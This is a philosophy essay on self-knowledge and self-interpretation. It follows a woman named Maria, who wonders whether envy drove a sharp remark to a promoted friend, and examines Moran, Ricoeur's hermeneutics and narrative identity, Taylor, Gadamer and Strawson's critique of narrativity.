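Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), agrees that I answer the question about my belief by thinking about the weather, but gives a different reason why I am entitled to. As a rational person, I take what I believe to be up to me, in that it depends on what I think the reasons support. I make up my mind by weighing the reasons, and so I know what I believe, much as I know that I intend to go to the sea in August because I have just decided to. If I could find out what I believed only by studying my behaviour, I would be alienated from my own belief.

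Moran's example of such alienation is a person in psychoanalysis who learns by interpreting evidence that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. She may be right and have excellent grounds, but she cannot yet express the anger as her own attitude. If she considers whether the parent really wronged her by dying, she will probably answer no. Sartre had described a gambler who has sincerely resolved never to gamble again. He knows what he intends because he has decided it, and he knows from his record that he may well gamble again tomorrow. He cannot replace either kind of knowledge with the other.

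Moran's account is strongest for beliefs and intentions, which normally answer to reasons. It does not apply to pains and itches, since nobody makes up their mind to have a headache, or to people's knowledge of their character and the causes of what they do. It also fails for feelings that persist in spite of reasons. A man who is sure that a spider is harmless may still be afraid of it, and he learns this from his racing heart. Moran can say that such a fear is partly alien to the man, but most people have several such feelings, and these are often the ones they most want to know about.

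### How Maria could have found out

At lunch, Maria could have learned some of what she wanted to know by thinking about the world. If somebody had asked whether she believed her friend deserved the promotion, she could have thought about the friend's work and answered. This method is less reliable for finding out whether she was glad. By thinking about a friend's good news, a person can work out what a friend ought to feel, and Maria might have said "I'm glad" on those grounds while feeling nothing much. If she knew that she was glad, it was because she felt it.

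The outward method could also have brought Maria partway to discovering her envy. If she had asked herself whether such a promotion would be good to have, she would have thought about the salary and the work, remembered her own application the year before, and realised that she still wanted the job. But one can want what a friend has without envying her, and however long Maria thought about the job, she would not have learned whether it pained her that her friend had it.

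Making up her mind would not have helped either, because she could have sincerely concluded that there was nothing to resent and still been envious. She would then have been like Moran's patient, who has to learn about her own anger from evidence.

So Ryle and Carruthers describe Maria best a week later. She interprets what she did as a colleague who had been there would, but with some extra evidence, such as a sinking feeling when her friend mentioned the salary. Nisbett and Wilson give her a reason to be careful, though, because envy of a promoted friend is a stock explanation that anyone who heard the story would offer. If Maria has only asked herself why people snap at friends who have been promoted, her answer is no better than the shoppers' remarks about the knit, though it may happen to be true.

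By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, she would have to do better than an outsider who knew only the outline. The sinking feeling might help her do that, if she remembers it correctly. But she has been thinking about envy for some time, and people who have settled on an explanation easily remember things that fit it. If she had mentioned the feeling to someone on the afternoon of the lunch, before she had any theory, that would be better evidence than anything she can recall now.

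## Understanding oneself through signs and stories

Maria learned the word "envy" as a child, from fairy tales about jealous sisters and from adults who told her not to mind what her cousin had. A week after the lunch, she used it to make sense of an evening that had puzzled her. Carruthers would say she was interpreting evidence, as a colleague might. Philosophers in the hermeneutic tradition agree that people know themselves by interpretation, but they also ask where the words and stories come from. Hermeneutics began as the art of interpreting scripture, laws and ancient texts, and later philosophers extended it to actions and whole lives.

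### What a raised arm means

In "Life in Quest of Narrative", an essay in a volume edited by Wood, the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur gives the example of a person raising an arm, who may be greeting someone, hailing a taxi or voting. An observer could trace every nerve signal that lifted the arm and still not know which. The observer would need to know, for instance, that this is a meeting and that the chair has just asked who is in favour. The gesture is a vote only because there is a custom of voting. To interpret it, in the hermeneutic sense, is to grasp its meaning through the language, customs and history to which it belongs.

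Inferring an infection from a fever is different from taking a raised arm as a vote. The infection causes the fever whatever anyone thinks fevers mean, and a blood test can confirm it. Someone who doubts that the raised arm was a vote will check the rules of the meeting, and will learn nothing more by looking for something hidden behind the gesture.

In human affairs the two kinds of enquiry are hard to keep apart. Maria's remark to her friend had a meaning, since it was a put-down and not a joke, and it also had a cause. "It was envy" answers both questions. Ricoeur thought that Freud's work also combined the two. Bernstein (2013), in *Ricœur's Freud*, explains that Ricoeur found two languages in Freud, one for forces, such as wishes that press for release, and one for meanings that an analyst has to decipher. Ricoeur held that psychoanalysis needs both. This view is a better defence of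 Freud than treating him purely as a reader of meanings, though it does not answer Grünbaum.

### The wounded cogito

Ricoeur began as a follower of Husserl, whose *Ideas* he translated in the margins of his copy while a prisoner of war in Germany. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Ricoeur*, the problem of evil changed his method. He concluded that inspecting our own consciousness cannot explain why we have done wrong. To speak of wrongdoing, people resort to images such as a stain or a burden, which have more than one meaning and need interpreting.

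During the 1960s he turned this into a general argument about self-knowledge. *Ricoeur and the Hermeneutics of the Subject* quotes the main passages, which come to this:

1. Whenever I think, it is certain that I exist.
2. This certainty does not tell me who I am, and I cannot get any further by dwelling on it.
3. I have no direct view of myself that would tell me.
4. What I immediately take myself to be is often false.
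5. But my life expresses itself in what I do, what I make and what I care about.
6. So I can learn who I am only by interpreting these expressions, and I must interpret them critically.

Ricoeur calls the cogito "a truth as vain as it is invincible" because of steps 1 and 2. Step 3 is close to the views of Malebranche and Kant, who also denied that self-awareness reveals one's nature.

Step 4 comes from Marx, Nietzsche and Freud, whom Ricoeur calls "protagonists of suspicion". Marx thought that people's ideas of what is fair tend to suit the interests of their class. A landlord, for example, may sincerely believe that he opposes rent controls out of love of liberty. Nietzsche suspected that much moral condemnation is the resentment of the weak, and Freud traced conscious thoughts to repressed wishes. They disagree about what lies behind our beliefs about ourselves, but all three theories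 imply that an honest person may be badly wrong about their own motives. Ricoeur inferred that consciousness is a task, something a person has to achieve.

Ricoeur called the result the *wounded cogito*, which "posits but does not possess itself" (quoted in Brennan, 2015, *Paul Ricoeur's Hermeneutics of the Self*). Anyone who thinks can affirm that they exist, but this does not tell them who they are. Husserl had already granted that the certainty of "I am" leaves one's past and habits obscure. Ricoeur added that even what seems clear may be an illusion.

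Ricoeur sometimes puts step 4 more strongly, saying that consciousness is false "first of all". His argument doesn't need this stronger claim, which is hard to believe. People who think they are thirsty usually are. If everything we immediately noticed about ourselves were false, we would also have nothing to check an interpretation against. Maria can test the idea that she was envious only if she can trust some things she remembers noticing, such as a sinking feeling.

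The word "only" in step 6 is too strong if it covers everything in a mind, since nobody has to interpret their works to know that they have a toothache. It is much more plausible if it is limited to the question Ricoeur cares about, which is who a person is. A man who thinks he is devoted to music but hasn't opened his piano for ten years can learn something about himself from that fact.

The cogito is also not quite as vain as Ricoeur says. I can fail to recognise the signs of my life as mine, as Oedipus did. To understand myself by interpreting my works, I must already be able to think of them as mine, which requires the "I" that the cogito contains.

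Ricoeur described two kinds of interpretation. One is suspicious and tries to unmask, and the other tries to recover what we can learn from a symbol. He thought each needed the other. Raynova (2023), in *Zwischen Verdacht und Vertrauen* ("Between Suspicion and Trust"), complains that many readers remember only the suspicion. Bernstein shares Ricoeur's hope of joining the two, but finds the last part of Ricoeur's book on Freud, which attempts this, the least satisfactory. The difficulty is also practical. Someone who has learned to suspect her own motives can also suspect the motives behind her latest confession, and she needs some reason to stop.

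### From "I" to "self"

Ricoeur's later answer is in *Oneself as Another* (1990), which grew out of lectures he gave in Edinburgh in 1986. There he begins with the self instead of "I". The word "self" is part of "yourself" and "herself" as well as "myself", so it does not favour the first person. He asks who is speaking, who is acting, who is telling the story and who is responsible. He objects that Descartes' thinking thing exists only for an instant and has no history, whereas a person who admits today to breaking a window yesterday does have one.

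In "Narrative Identity", another essay in Wood's volume, Ricoeur distinguishes two ways of lasting through time, *sameness* and *selfhood*. An oak has sameness because it has grown from the sapling without interruption. A court that tries an old man for crimes committed in a war must also establish sameness, using photographs and witnesses to show that he is the same man. Selfhood shows most clearly in keeping a promise. If I promise in spring to help you move house in autumn, I can still keep my word even if I have lost all interest in you by then.

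Ricoeur uses the distinction against Parfit's impersonal way of describing a life and his claim that personal identity is not what matters. Ricoeur asks to whom it does not matter. The question is clever but does not refute Parfit, who could reply that it does not matter to him, since he accepts that there are people and denies only that they are anything more than their bodies and experiences.

Ricoeur uses the word *attestation* for a person's assurance of being a self, which for him means someone who can act, promise and answer for what they do. *The Concept of Attestation in the Philosophy of Paul Ricoeur*, a 2001 dissertation, quotes his definition, "the credence and the trust" of existing as a self. This assurance is more like believing in a witness than believing a theorem. There is no proof that the witness is honest, and false testimony can be corrected only by better testimony.

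When Sartre's gambler tells his wife that he has given up gambling, for example, he cannot prove it, and his record counts against him. He is vouching for himself, and he will still be doing so after a year away from the casino, though his word will be more credible by then.

Ricoeur says attestation has no guarantee, but he also calls it "trust greater than any suspicion". The second phrase cannot apply to every promise, since the gambler's wife may be right to be more suspicious than trusting. It makes better sense as a claim about trusting oneself in general. If I suspect that I have been lying to myself about my motives, I must think I can tell the truth about some of them, or there would be no point in asking. So my suspicion of myself cannot be total. This does not tell me when to stop suspecting myself in a given case. Attestation covers far more than the certainty that I exist, but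 it is much weaker, because a person can trust themselves and be wrong.

Scholars disagree about how far Ricoeur changed his mind. Domenico Jervolino and Johann Michel think *Oneself as Another* continues his earlier enquiry into the subject in more careful language. Brennan argues that it breaks with that enquiry, including the idea of the wounded cogito. She points out that Ricoeur himself announces a break, and she regards attestation as the strongest evidence because it replaces the search for certainty with trust. She makes a good case that his aims changed. But Ricoeur could stop treating certainty as the foundation of philosophy and still accept that whoever doubts their existence exists, so step 1 of the older argument could survive the break.

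### Telling one's own story

Ricoeur holds that people understand who they are largely by telling stories. He borrows Aristotle's idea of a plot, which combines things as different as plans, accidents, encounters and unintended results into one story. Maria's week contains an old application form, a lunch, a sharp remark and a sleepless hour. These have little to do with each other as a list, but once she puts them into a plot, the application form explains the remark.

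The identity gained in this way is *narrative identity*. Ricoeur thinks it avoids a bad choice between a self that never changes and a mere succession of states. A character in a novel can change a great deal and still be recognisably the same character, because the plot connects the changes. His account even covers characters such as the hero of Robert Musil's *The Man Without Qualities*, who has hardly any lasting traits. If the hero asks who he is and answers "nobody much", he has still answered the question "who?"

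Ricoeur says that we try to discover our narrative identity "and not simply to impose" it. A patient brings an analyst scraps of memories and dreams, hoping to draw from them a story that is more bearable and easier to understand. A judge tries to make sense of a defendant who was tangled up in events long before anyone recounted them. In both cases the life already contained material for a story. Ricoeur adds that we can become the narrators of our lives without becoming their authors. Maria can choose whether to begin her story with the application or the lunch, but she did not bring about her friend's promotion.

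This is hard to reconcile with another of his remarks, also quoted in *Ricoeur and the Hermeneutics of the Subject*, that it makes little difference whether the stories that give us an identity are true or false. Laitinen (2014), in *Charles Taylor and Paul Ricoeur on Self Interpretations and Narrative Identity*, quotes a footnote in which Ricoeur calls a life story "a fictional history or, if one prefers, a historical fiction". False stories do form people, and can give them an identity in the sense of an idea of who they are, but they cannot give them self-knowledge. A boy who grows up falsely believing that his grandfather hid refugees during the war may become braver because of it, but the belief gives him no knowledge of his grandfather. Similarly, a woman who tells herself for thirty years that she gave up a singing career for her children, when nobody had offered her one, does not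 know her own past.

Recent writers on Ricoeur have tended to develop the constructive side. Bruzzone (2025), writing on intellectual autobiography, argues that people who narrate their lives reshape them as well as reporting facts, and that they do this with and for other people. Feyles, in *Narrative Identity and the Three Fundamental Theses*, takes up Ricoeur's view that the self always involves something other than itself, namely one's body, other people and one's conscience, and finds a counterpart to each in narrative. This adds a check missing from the "true or false" remark. Maria is also a character in her friend's story, and the friend may remember that Maria was rude before anyone had mentioned work.

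### Does calling it envy make it envy?

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor goes further than saying that we interpret our feelings. In his essay "Self-Interpreting Animals", he argues that our interpretations are partly what our feelings consist in. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. To feel shame or remorse is to experience a situation as having a certain significance, for example as humiliating, or as a wrong that I have done.
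2. What significance I can find in a situation depends partly on the words I have for it.
3. So if I come to accept a new description, I may experience the situation differently.
4. In that case my feeling has changed, and not just my opinion of it.

Suppose a woman has felt guilty for years about leaving her home town. She comes to think that she wronged nobody and that her feeling is grief for a place that has changed. If she really sees it this way, she will stop looking for ways to make amends. The feeling that remains is different from the one she set out to describe, so her feeling may not have been fully formed before she found words for it.

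Taylor does not think a feeling becomes whatever we call it. Descriptions can be shallow or self-serving, and some fit better than others. Accepting a word is also not enough to change a feeling. Moran's patient accepts the word "anger", but her feelings stay much the same. Step 2 is also less plausible for simple feelings, since an infant has no word for fear but is plainly afraid of loud noises.

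If Taylor is right, whether Maria discovered her envy or made it depends on what she felt before she found the word. If it already pained her at lunch that her friend had the job and she did not, she discovered her envy, even if she has since come to feel it more sharply. If she felt only a vague discomfort, it could have become envy, worry about money or regret at her own lack of effort, and by settling on "envy" she partly made the feeling what it now is. She now compares their salaries and notices her friend's new coat, as envious people do. If she was merely tired that evening, the word may have produced an envy that did not exist until she looked for it.

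In this last case, "I am envious" is true, but "I was envious at lunch" is false. Maria could easily infer the second from the first, since the envy she feels now is real and seems to confirm what she believes about the lunch. But a new description can change only what she feels from then on. Taylor's argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that there was a fact about what she felt at lunch, though the fact may have been that she felt something indefinite.

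### Better and worse interpretations

Ricoeur thinks one interpretation of a life can be better than another, even if a description can alter what it describes. He treats a first reading of a text as something like a guess, which the reader then has to test. The reader checks whether it makes sense of the whole text as well as the favourite passage, whether similar documents support it or later evidence contradicts it, and whether it stands up to a rival reading. When understanding fails, Ricoeur recommends turning to explanation, and he often said that one explains more in order to understand better.

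Maria can do the same. If she was only tired, she was probably short with other people that evening too. If she was envious, she may have cheered up when her friend complained about the hours and steered the conversation away from work. These are questions about what happened, and her friend might answer some of them better than she can. So whether a self-interpretation is good depends partly on causes, even if hermeneutic philosophers are mainly interested in meaning.

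Coherence alone is a poor test of an interpretation, because invented stories are often more coherent than true ones. The shoppers who said they chose their stockings for the fine knit had a coherent story. An interpretation is more convincing if it accounts for details that the person would rather forget or had no reason to expect, such as Maria's relief at the complaint about the hours. But a false interpretation can pass this test too, especially if the person has learned to expect the worst of themselves.

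Gadamer suggests that the passing of time can also help. In *Truth and Method* (1960) he argues that we judge new works of art badly because we share prejudices about them that we cannot see, and that some of these fade with time. He uses "prejudice" for any judgement we bring with us, good or bad, and thinks that nobody can understand anything without some. Time helps to separate the prejudices that make understanding possible from the ones that mislead. We usually notice a prejudice only when someone or something provokes it. Maria may not notice that she thinks of friendship as a kind of race until another friend is baffled by her account of the evening.

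Gadamer denies that later understanding is simply better than earlier understanding. He says that "we understand in a different way, if we understand at all." This may be true of a poem, which can have several good readings, but it doesn't fit the question of whether Maria was envious at lunch, where a later answer may be plainly more or less accurate than an earlier one. Over time she loses some of her prejudices, but she also loses her memories of the lunch.

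### Do stories distort?

In "Against Narrativity" (2004), the British philosopher Galen Strawson argues against the claims that people normally experience their lives as a narrative and that they need to do so to live well or be full persons. He quotes Ricoeur, who asks how people could give their lives as a whole an ethical character without gathering them into a story. Strawson sees no reason why anyone should have to give their life as a whole such a character.

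Strawson offers himself as a counterexample to the first claim. He remembers his past and knows that the human being who lived it was him, but he has little sense that the self he now experiences was there. He calls people like this *Episodic*, and those who do have such a sense *Diachronic*. He also mentions Henry James, who looked back on one of his own early books as if a distant relation had written it. If even a few people are like this and live decent, thoughtful lives, neither claim is true of everyone.

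Strawson's argument that stories distort is more important for self-knowledge. People who retell their lives tend to smooth and embellish them, usually in their own favour and often without noticing. Each time they recall an event, they may remember their last account of it more than the event itself. Someone who has told the story of her divorce forty times, for example, may remember the marriage poorly. Strawson concludes that habitual storytellers risk moving further from the truth about themselves.

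In Wood's summary, David Carr replies to a similar charge by arguing that narrative does not force a shape on shapeless events. Even hearing a tune, as Husserl showed, is more than hearing one note after another, and actions already have a beginning, a middle and an end. Storytellers select, but so does everyone, by paying attention to one thing and not another. This is a good answer to the view that life is a jumble until someone narrates it. It does not answer Strawson's worry, though, because the distortion comes from how people tell the story, and they can embellish an event that already has a shape as easily as one that has none.

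The case of D.B. supports Strawson in one respect. D.B. had no memories of his past and could hardly have told the story of his life, yet he knew his own character. So people can know some things about themselves, even their lasting traits, without a story.

Strawson is less convincing if he means that people could do without stories altogether. Maria cannot understand why she snapped at her friend unless she connects that evening with something earlier, such as the lunch or her failed application. Strawson can accept a story this short, because he thinks that a claim about narrative becomes trivial if making coffee counts as a narrative. He objects to the story of a whole life. He seems to be right that such a story brings temptations and that it is optional, since a person can understand many of their evenings without deciding what their life has been about.

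### Must self-knowledge always be incomplete?

Gadamer writes, "To be historically means that knowledge of oneself can never be complete." He does not blame this on laziness or lack of time. It follows, he thinks, from the kind of beings we are. His reasons come to this:

1. Whatever I understand, I understand from within a situation that history has given me, with its language, customs and concerns.
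2. This situation affects in advance which questions seem worth asking and what I will notice.
3. I could know my situation completely only by standing outside it.
4. I am always in some situation.
5. So I can never know my situation, or myself, completely.

Steps 1 and 2 are persuasive. Maria asks whether she was envious. A medieval nun might have asked whether she had sinned, and a career adviser would ask whether Maria needed a new job. Each would find something the others missed.

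The argument depends mostly on step 3, and Gadamer says little to support it. Someone who has never left a house can draw an accurate plan of it. Gadamer could answer that a situation is not fixed like a house, because we take part in the tradition we are trying to understand and change it as we go. That would explain why our knowledge is always a little out of date, but it does not show that anything must escape us for good, any more than the regress of reflection did. His point about provocation helps more. If I notice a prejudice only when something challenges it, I cannot go through my prejudices one by one and be sure I have reached the last. But this shows only that I could never *know* my self-knowledge was complete, as Descartes had already told Arnauld. It does not show that my self-knowledge is never complete.

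To some extent, then, Gadamer assumes incompleteness and does not prove it. He contrasts his view with Hegel's, on which history could become fully transparent to itself, but here he rejects Hegel's "absolute knowledge" without refuting it. In another passage, reproduced in Hyperlogos' *Gadamer (VM): Dasein*, he says that we "will have to hold firmly to the standpoint of finiteness", which sounds like a decision to take that view. Ricoeur's readers often argue in the same way. Portocarrero (2022), in *Ricœur's Conflict of Interpretations in the Making*, writes that because we are finite we cannot grasp ourselves in a total reflection, and that every interpretation is open to revision. Every interpretation may well be open to revision, but that does not show that it is incomplete, since a list of the coins in my pocket is also open to revision and may still be complete.

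Gadamer comes near to a better argument when he says that new sources of understanding keep emerging. The American philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because the description depends on how long the war went on. Much of what people want to know about their lives also depends on later events. Whether Maria's outburst was the beginning of the end of a friendship or a silly quarrel depends on what she and her friend do next. Even on her deathbed she could not settle the question, because her friend might still do something that changes the answer, such as publishing a memoir.

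So nobody can finish saying what the events of a life mean while other things keep happening. This does not limit what they can know about their own minds, because the later events are not in the mind. Even if Maria had known every thought and feeling she had at that lunch, and so had total self-knowledge for an hour, she would not have known whether she and her friend would be speaking in ten years.
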